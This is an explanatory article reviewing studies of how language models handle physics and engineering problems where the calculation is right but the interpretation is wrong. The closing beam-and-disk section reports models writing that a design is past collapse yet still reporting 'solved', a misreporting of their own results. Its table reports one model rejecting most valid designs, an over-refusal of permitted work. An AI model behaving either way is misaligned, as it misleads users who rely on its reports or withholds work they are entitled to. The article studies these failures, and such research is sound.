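The coordination code comes closest to measuring the gap between calculation and concept, because a model fails it when it reaches one conclusion but gives a different answer. Two researchers independently coded 180 GPT-5.2 responses and disagreed on two of 540 decisions. One person coded the remaining responses. The codes describe what a model wrote, which may differ from how it arrived at its answer.

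Gemini 3 Flash gave 19 wrong answers out of 630, and in all of them it misread the picture but applied the right physics. Gemini 3 Pro gave 72 wrong answers. It misread the picture in all of them and also got the physics wrong in eight. Neither model made any coordination errors.

GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 168 wrong answers, which included all three kinds of error. Misreading the picture was the main error on the questions where it did worst. In all 17 of its wrong answers about orbital motion, it read the picture correctly but got the physics wrong. Fifteen wrong answers had coordination errors, but 12 of these, all about a pendulum, also had wrong physics. In the other three, GPT-5.2 read the picture correctly and reasoned correctly but still chose the wrong answer.

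One of the three was about an apple falling from a tree, as seen from an accelerating train. GPT-5.2 correctly explained why the apple follows a straight line. But it then wrote that a falling apple is a projectile, so its path must be a parabola, and chose that answer.

In the pendulum question, a pendulum on a rigid rod is in free fall. Gravity no longer pulls the weight back relative to the pivot, so the weight keeps circling at constant speed. In 12 of 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 rejected this and concluded that the weight moves in a straight line. It then chose "parabolic motion" as "the closest description".

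### The drone that seemed to fly diagonally

The clearest misreading came in a question about relative velocity. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat, and a drone flies from point P to point Q on the opposite bank. The task is to decide whether Alice sees the drone move faster than Roberto does, slower or at the same speed, or whether this can't be determined. Only the picture shows that the drone flies at right angles to the boat's path.

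To find the drone's velocity relative to Alice, one subtracts the boat's velocity from the drone's. If the drone has speed $v_d$, the boat has speed $v_b$ and the angle between their directions is $\theta$, the drone's speed as seen by Alice is

$$v = \sqrt{v_d^2 + v_b^2 - 2v_dv_b\cos\theta}$$

At a right angle the cosine is zero, so $v$ is greater than $v_d$ whatever the two speeds are. Alice therefore measures a higher speed for the drone than Roberto does.

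GPT-5.2 without reasoning answered "impossible to determine" all 30 times. The picture is drawn in perspective, which makes the line from P to Q look diagonal, and the model misread the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction. It understood relative velocity well enough to give the correct answer for such a drone. The cosine is then positive, so the drone seems slower to Alice if $v_b$ is less than $2v_d\cos\theta$ and faster if it is more.

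More reasoning fixed some errors but hardly helped with this one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Tufino and colleagues.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone seen from a boat | 93 | 40 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 84 |
| Liquid on a smooth slope | 100 | 100 | 7 | 60 | 90 | 21 |
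| Liquid on a rough slope | 57 | 33 | 3 | 23 | 13 | 39 |
| Pendulum in free fall | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Orbital motion | 100 | 100 | 43 | 97 | 93 | 81 |

GPT-5.2 had mostly got the physics wrong on the pendulum and orbital questions, and reasoning almost eliminated those errors. On the drone question, where it had misread the picture, it still failed with reasoning at least 26 times out of 30.

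Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so the researchers then tested its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with slightly different settings. It answered the drone question correctly in only 5 of 30 attempts. Huang's program, which got full marks on the physics olympiad's theory problems, is built around this same model.

On the smooth-slope question, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 responses but still answered correctly every time, because its mistake concerned one of the wrong options.

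On the rough slope, one of GPT-5.2's responses reached the correct answer because two errors cancelled out. The question is how steeply the water surface tilts in a container sliding down the slope. Without friction the surface would settle parallel to the slope, and friction makes it less steep. The response concluded that the surface would be steeper than the slope, which is impossible, but it also misread the picture and so chose the correct option.

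### Why a high score does not rule out the missile error

The inventory is good evidence against the idea that models generally don't understand relative velocity. All three models answered 11 of the 21 questions correctly on nearly every attempt, and most of their failures on the others came from misreading the pictures. But Gardner's puzzle has no picture, so a misread diagram can't explain ChatGPT's answer of 817.

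A model could also get full marks on the inventory and still make ChatGPT's mistake. The drone question asks which speed is greater, without giving any numbers. ChatGPT could combine two speeds but went wrong when it had to use the result. The inventory hardly tests that step because it requires so little calculation. The three coordination errors show that a model can abandon a correct conclusion, but those conclusions came from arguments in words, not from numbers.

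Progress may well explain the difference in results between the two tests, since more than two years separate ChatGPT's 817 from the inventory. But the tests require different things, so a fairer comparison would give a newer model the missile puzzle with new numbers and a new story.

Another problem about moving observers does require a calculation. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts check answers to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. In one problem, an observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135 degrees from both. The task is to find the ratio of $1-\cos\theta_{14}$ to $1-\cos\theta_{34}$, where $\theta_{14}$ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4.

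Motion changes the angles, but special relativity keeps one combination of them the same for all observers:

$$\frac{(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})}{(1-\cos\theta_{34})(1-\cos\theta_{12})}$$

For the first observer all the angles are equal, so this combination is 1, and it must be 1 for the second observer as well. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}} = \frac{1-\cos 90^\circ}{1-\cos 135^\circ} = 2-\sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$$

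The model got this right. The official answer, $-\sqrt{2}$, was wrong because whoever wrote it did the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. They should have noticed the error from the minus sign alone, since a cosine is never greater than 1 and so neither the numerator nor the denominator of the ratio can be negative.

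## University physics problems: correct working with a wrong direction or an impossible result

In the summer of 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original science problems at high-school and college level, giving it a tool to do the calculations. One version could send requests to Wolfram Alpha, which solves equations and looks up scientific data. The other could write and run Python code with Code Interpreter. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) reports the results.

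The tools helped GPT-4 substantially with calculation. One problem asked for the gravitational pull between a hollow gold ball and a hollow copper one. Without tools, GPT-4 wrote the correct formulas but got an answer about 8,000 times too small. With either tool, it got the right answer. Its remaining mistakes with the tools therefore came mostly from choosing the wrong equations or misreading the situation or the result.

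Davis and Aaronson wrote the problems before trying either tool and opened a new chat for nearly every one. Thirty-two problems are calculations with deliberately arbitrary details, and 20 are calculations someone might do out of curiosity. The other 53, such as what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse, need no calculation. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 scored 8.25 out of 32 on the arbitrary problems, 14.3 out of 20 on the curious ones and 30.7 out of 53 on the rest. With Code Interpreter, it scored 10, 13.8 and 34.2. Random guessing would have scored 22.6 on those last 53.

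Davis and Aaronson rated GPT-4's performance at the level of a middling undergraduate, but warned that their test sets were too small and haphazard for statistical analysis. They found that GPT-4 could sometimes but not reliably recognize when a tool had returned a physically meaningless result, and that it had little ability to work out what had gone wrong.

### Impossible answers from the tools

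Sometimes GPT-4 interpreted a strange result correctly. Aaronson and Davis asked how large an asteroid would have to be before an Olympic high jumper could not escape its gravity by jumping. Wolfram Alpha solved GPT-4's equation and returned radii of -5,405, 0 and 5,405 metres. GPT-4 rejected the negative and zero radii as physically meaningless and gave a diameter of 10.8 kilometres, close to the expected 10.

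It did worse on a problem in which a single molecule of salt has the same kinetic energy as a small block of zinc moving at 100 metres per second. The task is to find $1 - v/c$, where $v$ is the molecule's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. Davis and Aaronson (2024) published both versions' responses in *“Arbitrary Numerical” Science Problems*. Each version used the school formula for kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and got a speed of about 2.6 × 10¹³ metres per second, nearly 88,000 times the speed of light. Each then answered −87,665.67.

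The subtraction is correct, but a negative value of $1 - v/c$ means that the molecule is moving faster than light. The Wolfram Alpha version reported the result without comment. The Code Interpreter version identified such a speed as "not physically possible according to the theory of relativity", flagged a possible mistake in the problem, and prompted the user to check it.

The problem did have a flaw, since it gave the block's side as "2" without a unit, but that had nothing to do with the impossible speed. The school formula works only at speeds far below that of light. In relativity the kinetic energy is

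$$E_k = (\gamma - 1)mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

For this molecule $\gamma$ is about 3.9 billion, and $1 - v/c$ is about $1/(2\gamma^2)$, or 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰. The molecule moves very slightly slower than light. (Davis and Aaronson had first published an answer four times too small, because they left the ½ out of the block's kinetic energy.)

Here the formula was wrong and the measurements were right, the reverse of the textbook problem about a wave at twice the speed of light. After noticing that a result is impossible, the solver still has to find out whether the error is in the question or in their own working.

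GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha also wrongly rejected another valid problem. The problem describes a satellite that passes over both poles and orbits the Earth in the time the Earth takes to rotate once. GPT-4's answer was that such an orbit is contradictory, but the orbital period depends on the satellite's distance from the Earth, and the orbit can have any tilt. The error seems to come from confusing this orbit with the special case of a satellite that stays above one point on the equator.

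### A year's journey to the nearest star

The relativity problem in the other numerical set asks how much antimatter would send a spacecraft as heavy as the International Space Station to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, in one year as its crew experiences it. The star is 4.25 light years away, so the ship seems to need to travel faster than light. It doesn't, because less time passes aboard a fast ship than on Earth. If $v$ is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the journey takes $4.25/v$ years on Earth and

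$$\frac{4.25}{v}\sqrt{1 - v^2}$$

years for the crew. Setting this equal to 1 gives a speed of 0.973. Reaching it takes about 706,000 kilograms of antimatter, if the ship accelerates quickly and never slows down.

GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha assumed that the ship's velocity had to change by twice the speed of light, once on the way up and once on the way down. It put this into a formula that is valid only for changes smaller than the speed of light, and Wolfram Alpha returned a complex number, one containing the square root of −1. GPT-4 recognised that a force can't be a complex number and identified the cause as a velocity change greater than the speed of light.

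It then tried 1.98 times the speed of light and got another complex number. It took this to mean that the crew couldn't make the trip in a year, when the impossible result only showed that the set-up was wrong. It made several more requests, including one that told Wolfram Alpha that $F = ma$ and asked for $F$, then stopped without an answer.

The Code Interpreter version got much closer, with 676,200 kilograms. Its first calculation gave a velocity of −291 million metres per second, and it apologised for a mistake because the velocity was negative. But the equation contains only the square of the velocity, so both signs solve it, and the sign had no physical meaning here. GPT-4 rearranged the formula, got the same speed with a plus sign and the same amount of antimatter, and accepted the answer.

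The model missed the real mistake. It had used 4.22 light years for the distance and 4.22 years for the journey time on Earth, which would be true only for a ship travelling at the speed of light. At the speed it calculated, the journey would take the crew about 1.03 years, which is eleven days too long. Putting the speed back into the original question would have shown this. Aaronson and Davis gave it half credit.

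In the same transcript, GPT-4 made an error that they don't comment on. Its explanation gives the formula for time dilation upside down, which would make the crew age more than people on Earth. The code it then ran has the formula the right way up, so the calculation is correct and checking only the number would not reveal the error.

### Right numbers with the wrong words

The clean example of a calculation-concept gap in these transcripts comes from mathematics. Aaronson and Davis asked for the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix is invertible, meaning that another matrix can undo its effect. The entries are all 0 or 1, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The answer is

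$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{15}{16}\times\cdots \approx 0.289$$

Wolfram Alpha returned this as an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits in both the numerator and the denominator. GPT-4 shortened it to roughly 4.59 × 10³⁰¹ divided by 1.59 × 10³⁰². Both powers of ten are wrong, but the errors cancel and the ratio is still 0.289. GPT-4 then described the ratio as "a very small number, close to zero", although it means that more than a quarter of such matrices are invertible.

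Aaronson and Davis deducted two points out of ten for that remark in their comment on the transcript, but the results table in their main paper shows full marks for the answer.

One question was how big the Earth would be if it collapsed into a black hole. GPT-4 gave the correct radius, 8.87 millimetres, with either tool. Aaronson and Davis also tried the older GPT-3.5 without tools. It gave about 9 millimetres, but spent most of its answer explaining that the Earth can't really collapse and telling the user to "rest assured". They judged the answer "Correct, but somewhat misses the point". GPT-3.5 missed the point of a hypothetical question rather than the meaning of a number, so its answer isn't an example of the gap, although the comment sounds like a description of it.

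That answer gets the number and the main conclusion right but the physical reason wrong. GPT-3.5 explained that the Earth resists collapse mainly because of pressure from nuclear reactions in its core. Stars hold themselves up this way, but the Earth avoids collapse because its rock and metal resist being squeezed.

The Doppler problem in the arbitrary set shows how different an ordinary error looks. A train can whistle two notes, middle C and the next F up. It sounds the lower note as it approaches a station and the higher one after it has passed, and people on the platform hear the pitch drop by a whole tone. The whistle really rose by five semitones, and listeners heard it fall by two, so the train's motion must account for a drop of seven. Each semitone is a factor of $2^{1/12}$ in frequency. With $s$ for the speed of sound, 343 metres per second, and $v$ for the speed of the train,

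$$\frac{s+v}{s-v} = 2^{7/12}$$

and the train is travelling at 68.4 metres per second.

With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 misinterpreted the problem. It took the approaching train's C to sound a whole tone below F, misidentified that note as E instead of E flat, and answered 86.94 metres per second. The Code Interpreter version interpreted the problem correctly, but for the approaching train it used $f' = f(s+v)/s$ instead of $f' = fs/(s-v)$. The formula it used applies to a listener moving towards a stationary whistle. It correctly raises the pitch, but by the wrong amount, and the final answer was 64.87 metres per second. This error is the reverse of calculating correctly but missing what the result means.

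### The pendulum and the two nuclei

Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same 105 problems to o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. By Davis's count, it correctly answered 24 of the 32 arbitrary problems, 18 of the 20 curious ones and 48 of the 53 without calculation. It had no trouble with the zinc block, the train, the antimatter or the random matrix. The problems and answers had been online for a year, so the model could have seen them in training, but Davis doubted that this explained much of the improvement. Davis compared its performance to that of a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and Wikipedia. Most of the remaining errors involved space and direction.

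One of them concerns a pendulum that hangs on a two-metre cord from a ceiling three metres high. Someone pulls it 25 degrees to one side, lets go, and cuts the cord when it is 10 degrees past the vertical on the far side. The question is how far it lands from where it was let go.

The speed at the cut follows from how far the weight has dropped since its release:

$$v = \sqrt{2g \cdot 2(\cos 10^\circ - \cos 25^\circ)} \approx 1.75 \text{ m/s}$$

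This formula doesn't give a direction, but the weight has already passed the lowest point, so it must be moving up. Its velocity has an upward component of $v \sin 10^\circ$, about 0.30 metres per second, which o1-preview took to be downward. Davis described the rest of its solution as nearly correct.

The mistake changes the final answer only slightly. A rising weight stays in the air for 0.49 seconds and lands 2.36 metres from the release point. With the sign reversed and everything else correct, it stays in the air for 0.43 seconds and lands 2.27 metres away. That distance is 4% too short. Davis and Aaronson normally allowed an error of 1%, but Davis still left the pendulum out of the list of eight wrong answers. A grader who allowed 5% would also have missed the mistake.

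It is debatable whether this counts as a gap, because the final answer is wrong. But the problem has several steps, and the speed at the cut is the answer to the first. The model got that speed right, or nearly so, and then misjudged what the weight was doing at that moment. In Redish's terms, a failure to interpret one result became a modelling error in the next step.

GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha didn't get that far in 2023. It also found the right formula for the speed at the cut, but then calculated the weight's fall using the time an object would take to drop from the ceiling to the floor, though nothing in the problem falls that far. It answered 1.35 metres, which Davis and Aaronson called meaningless as well as wrong.

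In another problem, two phosphorus nuclei are alone in space, one at the origin and the other at (10, 10, 10), with distances in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The task is to find the acceleration of the nucleus at the origin. Both nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and the nucleus at the origin must accelerate away from the other. Each component of its acceleration is −1.94 × 10²⁷ ångströms per second squared.

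GPT-4 with Code Interpreter answered 1.94 × 10²⁷ in the direction (1, 1, 1). Multiplying the number by that vector gives components of the right size but the wrong sign. Davis and Aaronson point out that the number is too small by a factor of √3 if it is meant as the total acceleration. The Wolfram Alpha version made several mistakes, such as leaving the neutrons out of the mass, and also had the acceleration pointing "from the origin to the other nucleus". A year later, o1-preview also had the nuclei attracting each other, and it got the size of the acceleration somewhat wrong.

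Coulomb's law makes this error easy. It gives the strength of the force as

$$F = \frac{k q_1 q_2}{r^2}$$

and students usually work out the direction separately, from the rule that like charges repel. A solver can put all the numbers in correctly without ever using that rule. The same set includes a problem about six masses in space that attract one another by gravity, where a force towards the other body is correct. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter got that one exactly right. Possibly it had learned a routine that always points towards the other body, which works for gravity and fails for two positive charges, but two problems aren't enough to tell.

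A problem about IQ scores has the same structure. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the problem asks at which score $n$ the number of people with IQ $n$ exceeds the number with $n + 1$ by the most. The curve climbs most steeply near 85 and falls most steeply near 115, so the answer is about 114.5. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter found both steep points and answered "85 and 115", although near 85 the higher score is more common. The model o1-preview answered the reverse question, giving the point where people with IQ $n + 1$ outnumber those with IQ $n$ by the most.

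### A mean wavelength of infinity

One of o1-preview's errors at first looks like a failure to see what a formula implies. (Davis calls it problem 8 in the discussion, but it is number 10 in the original list and in Davis's count of wrong answers.) The task is to find the average wavelength of photons whose energies follow a bell curve around 2 electronvolts, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no negative energies.

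A photon of energy $E$ has the wavelength $hc/E$, where $h$ is Planck's constant, so the average is

$$\int_0^\infty p(E)\,\frac{hc}{E}\,dE$$

where $p(E)$ is the probability density. Nearly all the photons have energies very close to 2 electronvolts, which corresponds to 620 nanometres, or orange light. But a bell curve never quite reaches zero. At $E = 0$ it still has a height of about $10^{-8684}$, and close to that point the integral behaves like this tiny number times

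$$\int_\varepsilon^\delta \frac{dE}{E} = \ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. However small a positive number is, multiplying it by infinity gives infinity. The average wavelength is therefore infinite, because of photons with almost no energy and enormous wavelengths.

Davis reports that o1-preview computed the integral without this divergence. This is a mathematical error rather than a calculation-concept gap, because the number itself was wrong. The model also didn't overlook anything about real light. The problem calls for the mathematical answer and includes a warning that it isn't physically plausible. Anyone who measured such a beam would find an average of about 620 nanometres, so physical intuition points towards the wrong answer.

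In 2023, GPT-4 set up the right integral and passed it to Wolfram Alpha, whose numerical routine missed the narrow peak and estimated the integral as zero. GPT-4's request then divided by that zero, so Wolfram Alpha returned "ComplexInfinity" and a list of errors. GPT-4 took this to mean that the integral did not converge, which happens to be true. Davis and Aaronson gave it three-quarters of a point, although they noted that Wolfram Alpha's output did not mean the integral diverged. Some of Singh's students similarly reached the right conclusion about the towed ships from a wrong formula.

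### A loop of wire that moves away

A study at University College London tested several generations of models on university physics questions and found a direction error that lasted through three of them. The questions come from Mok, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education*, who adapted them from the university's own exams and coursework to test how well models mark solutions. There are ten each on classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics, with a detailed mark scheme. Some questions ask for a calculation and its meaning together. One asks for the electric field above the end of a charged rod, then what the field becomes very far away and how to interpret that. (From far enough away, the rod acts like a single point of charge.)

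Donaldson, Navaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, had newer models solve each question three times, and people marked the solutions. They gave no marks for a correct final value that a model had forced out of flawed steps.

In the electromagnetism question that concerns direction, a long straight wire carries a constant current $I$ downwards. A square loop of wire with sides of length $L$ lies to its right, at a distance $d$. The current in the straight wire creates a magnetic field, and the first task is to find the flux, the total amount of field that passes through the loop:

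$$\Phi = \frac{\mu_0 I L}{2\pi}\ln\frac{d+L}{d}$$

where $\mu_0$ is a constant. Next, the loop moves away to the right at speed $v$. The field is weaker farther from the wire, so the flux falls, and a changing flux produces a voltage around the loop:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\mu_0 I L^2 v}{2\pi d(d+L)}$$

The next part of the question is whether the resulting current flows clockwise or counterclockwise. Lenz's law gives the direction, which the formula for the voltage doesn't show. According to the law, an induced current always creates a magnetic field that opposes the change in flux that caused it.

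By the right-hand rule, when the right thumb points down along the wire, the fingers curl in the direction of the wire's field. To the right of the wire, the field comes out of the page, towards the viewer. As the loop moves away, less of this field passes through it. The induced current opposes that loss by adding field in the same direction, which by the same rule requires a counterclockwise current.

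Conservation of energy gives the same answer without a hand rule. A counterclockwise current flows down the side of the loop nearest the wire, parallel to the current in the wire. Parallel currents attract, so the wire pulls the loop back, and moving it away takes work. If the current flowed clockwise, the wire would push the loop away. The loop would speed up, increasing the current and the push, and would gain energy without a source. A clockwise current is therefore impossible, though less obviously so than a speed of 6.00 × 10⁸ metres per second.

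In the last part of the question, the loop moves downwards, parallel to the wire. Its distance from the wire doesn't change, so the flux through it doesn't change either, and no current flows.

Nearly every model up to January 2025 scored 10 of the question's 11 marks on all three attempts. Donaldson and colleagues report that the models did the flux calculation correctly and lost the remaining mark on the direction of the current. The gap between calculating and interpreting is visible in the scores because the mark scheme gives a separate mark for the conclusion.

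Donaldson and colleagues attribute the error to the difficulty of representing left- and right-handedness in text, which leaves models with no three-dimensional picture to apply the right-hand rule to. That may be part of it, but a solver who couldn't tell the two directions apart would guess correctly about half the time. These models repeatedly gave the wrong direction, so something must have biased them towards it, and Donaldson and colleagues suggest a habit learned from similar problems. Reversing the current in the straight wire would test this, since a model that always gave the same direction would then be right. The paper doesn't include the direction in the mark scheme or the directions the models gave, so the mark scheme may also be wrong.

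The early models made a similar error in a question on relativity. A moving particle decays into two photons that travel in opposite directions along the x-axis, and the task is to find their wavelengths in the laboratory. The models consistently used the standard Lorentz transformation, which converts measurements from the laboratory frame to the particle's frame. They needed the inverse, which converts measurements back to the laboratory frame and differs only in the sign of the velocity.

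If the particle moves in the positive direction, the question's numbers give a wavelength of 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres for the photon that flies forward and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres for the one that flies backward. The wrong transformation gives the same two wavelengths but assigns each to the wrong photon. A grader who compared only the two numbers would miss the error, but a physicist could spot it from the Doppler effect, because light emitted forward by a moving source should have the shorter wavelength.

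### Near-perfect marks in late 2025

Donaldson and colleagues tested the later models on a subset of 18 questions, including the moving loop and the two photons. They left out a circuit problem that most early models had failed by misreading the diagram. The table shows the percentage of marks each model earned on these 18 questions.

| Generation | Model | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
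|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | GPT-4o | 83 | 87 | 59 |
| 1 (2024) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86 | 91 | 76 |
| 2 (December 2024) | o1 | 91 | 96 | 80 |
| 2 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94 | 97 | 76 |
| 3 (January 2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| 3 (January 2025) | o3-mini-high | 99 | 98 | 92 |
| 4 (June 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| 5 (late 2025) | GPT-5.1 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
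| 5 (late 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| 5 (late 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 98 | 97 |

By late 2025 the questions had become too easy to separate the best models. Some of the marks that models still lost in electromagnetism are weak evidence about their understanding. On one question, models often did not state explicitly that light is an electromagnetic wave, which Donaldson and colleagues attribute to the mark scheme. The omission is very unlikely to mean that GPT-5.1 lacked this knowledge.

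The models' errors on the moving loop were more serious. The earlier models hardly ever got the direction of the current right, and the late-2025 models did so only sometimes.

Getting the direction wrong barely changes the total score. The six electromagnetism questions carry 49 marks, or 147 over three attempts, and only three of those 147 depend on the direction of the current in the loop. A model that got the direction wrong every time and everything else right would score 98%. GPT-5.1 scored 98%, though it may have lost its three marks elsewhere.

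In early 2025, using a model as the marker would have hidden such errors even more. Donaldson and colleagues had models mark GPT-4o's solutions using the mark scheme, then compared their marks with human marks. Based on the trend in its marks, o1 would have given about 88% to a solution that a human marker gave zero, while Gemini 3 Pro would have given about 10%. Part of that improvement may come from a change in method, because the earlier models marked three solutions at once and the later ones marked each solution separately.

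## Engineering designs that would break, reported as solved

If the load on a beam is too heavy, the beam collapses and there is no stress to report, but the usual stress formula still gives a number. Two studies from October 2026 tested whether language models notice this kind of impossibility and refuse to report a solution. One also measured how precisely each model could calculate the limit that the design exceeded, so it is the most direct evidence so far on the calculation-concept gap.

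### A beam past its collapse load

Suppose a steel beam of length $L = 4$ metres, 50 millimetres wide and 100 millimetres deep, rests on a support at each end and carries a load $P$ at its middle. (This made-up example ignores the beam's own weight.) The bending moment, which is the turning effect the steel has to resist, is greatest at the middle, where it equals $M = PL/4$. A load of 40 kilonewtons, about the weight of four tonnes, produces a moment of 40 kilonewton-metres there.

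As long as the steel springs back when the load comes off, the stress is greatest at the top and bottom surfaces, where it is

$$\sigma = \frac{M}{bd^2/6}$$

for a beam of width $b$ and depth $d$. This steel yields at 250 megapascals, which means that it then stretches permanently without carrying any more stress. The surfaces reach that point at a load of 20.8 kilonewtons.

The beam doesn't collapse yet, because the steel inside is still elastic. As the load grows, the yielding spreads inwards until the whole cross-section at the middle carries 250 megapascals, squeezed in the top half and stretched in the bottom half. With $f_y$ for the yield stress, the largest moment it can resist is

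$$M_p = f_y\,\frac{bd^2}{4} = 250 \times \frac{50 \times 100^2}{4} = 31{,}250{,}000\ \text{N mm}$$

or 31.25 kilonewton-metres. The middle of the beam then gives way like a stiff hinge, which engineers call a plastic hinge, and the beam folds. This is plastic collapse, and here it happens at a load of 31.25 kilonewtons.

At 40 kilonewtons, 28% above the collapse load, the elastic formula gives a tidy 480 megapascals. The arithmetic is correct, but this steel can't carry 480 megapascals. The conceptual conclusion is that the beam would have collapsed, and it takes a second calculation to get there, because a stress above 250 doesn't always mean collapse. At 25 kilonewtons the same formula gives 300 megapascals, and the beam still stands with its outer layers yielded. Comparing 40 with 31.25 settles the matter. (Real steel hardens as it stretches, so a real beam carries somewhat more. The beam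 problems below exclude hardening, which makes the limit exact.)

### Twelve models tested at known limits

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, built problems around the load at which a beam collapses and the speed at which a spinning disk bursts. They made 4,860 calls to 12 models, including all follow-up experiments.

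In the beam problems, a steel beam lies across three supports, and the middle support sinks a little before two loads press down. A "load factor" multiplies both loads. The model has to find the factor at which the first plastic hinge forms, where it forms, and the largest factor at which repeated loading stops causing further permanent bending. It also has to find the bending moment that remains at the middle support after the loads are raised to a stated factor and then removed. Only this last answer depends on the stated factor. If that factor is above the collapse limit, the answer doesn't exist, because the beam collapses before it can be unloaded.

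In the disk problems, an engineer tests a turbine disk by spinning it once above its normal speed. The model has to calculate, among other things, how much the hole in the middle has grown afterwards. If the test speed is above the burst speed, the disk breaks apart and the hole can't be measured.

Two independent solvers computed every limit $c$, and Yang and Wang then chose the stated load or speed $d$ to lie a known distance from it:

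$$m = \frac{d}{c} - 1$$

For the 4-metre beam above, $m$ is 0.28. The main set had 20 impossible and 20 valid beams, between 0.3% and 30% from the limit. It also had 18 impossible and 18 valid disks, between 0.3% and 6% from the limit. Each reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve", in a block that software could read. The prompt didn't warn that some problems were impossible. A reply counted as a rejection if it reported "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

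A model might accept an impossible design because it can't calculate the limit, or because it can't tell that a load above the limit is impossible. It might also manage both and still report "solved". Yang and Wang therefore tested these abilities in separate conversations. Ten questions per model asked only for a limit, with no load or speed to judge. A later experiment, on new designs and three of the models, asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. The main test asked for full answers, with these results:

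| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid beams solved (of 20) | Valid disks solved (of 18) | Precise limits (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
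| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 17 | 9 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 together solved 59 of 60 valid beams but rejected only 3 of 60 impossible ones. Some of the beams they accepted were 10% or 30% past collapse, although their median errors when asked separately for the limit were at most 0.014%. Those separate questions used designs close to the limit, so they don't show what a model calculated in the replies that went wrong. Still, a model that usually gets the limit right to one part in several thousand is unlikely to miss a 30% overload through poor arithmetic. Yang and Wang had expected the disks to be harder because the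 burst speed looked harder to calculate, but all three models did better on them.

The rejection counts can be misleading without the other columns. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 valid ones, so its rejection of a beam is weak evidence that the beam is impossible. Gemini 4 Argon rejected only three impossible beams, but it accepted only two. It gave no answer for the other 15 because it reached the 45-minute time limit or the software reported repeated errors.

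The strongest models didn't show the gap on these problems. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. The 70 included 32 extra designs that were between 0.01% and 0.3% past the limit. None of the three models rejected a valid design. In one of the extra problems, the limit was 1.68934 and the stated load factor was 1.68951. Opus 5.5 noticed the difference, worked out the three answers that existed, and explained that it had to report "cannot solve" because the format allowed only one status.

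Fable 5.1 behaved more as if it allowed for rounding. On a set of beams made to find its threshold, it rejected none of the six that were 0.03% past the limit and all six that were 0.1% past it. This is defensible, since the original problems included no statement that their data were exact. If the printed lengths and loads are rounded, any main-set beam up to 3% past the limit could be possible. The beams 10% and 30% past the limit stayed impossible under every combination of rounding that Yang and Wang tried, so accepting those is much stronger evidence of a failure.

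### "Solved", with the collapse written out

One of these beams would collapse at a load factor of 1.701, but its stated load factor was 2.211. Opus 5 wrote that the load was beyond collapse, yet it still gave the remaining moment for a beam at the point of collapse and reported "solved".

Yang and Wang sorted 74 such accepted designs from Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by what the replies contained. In 27 replies, all from the two Opus models, the model wrote that the design was past its limit, or at least gave a limit lower than the stated load or speed. In 29 replies, the answer fitted a changed version of the problem. The remaining 18 replies showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

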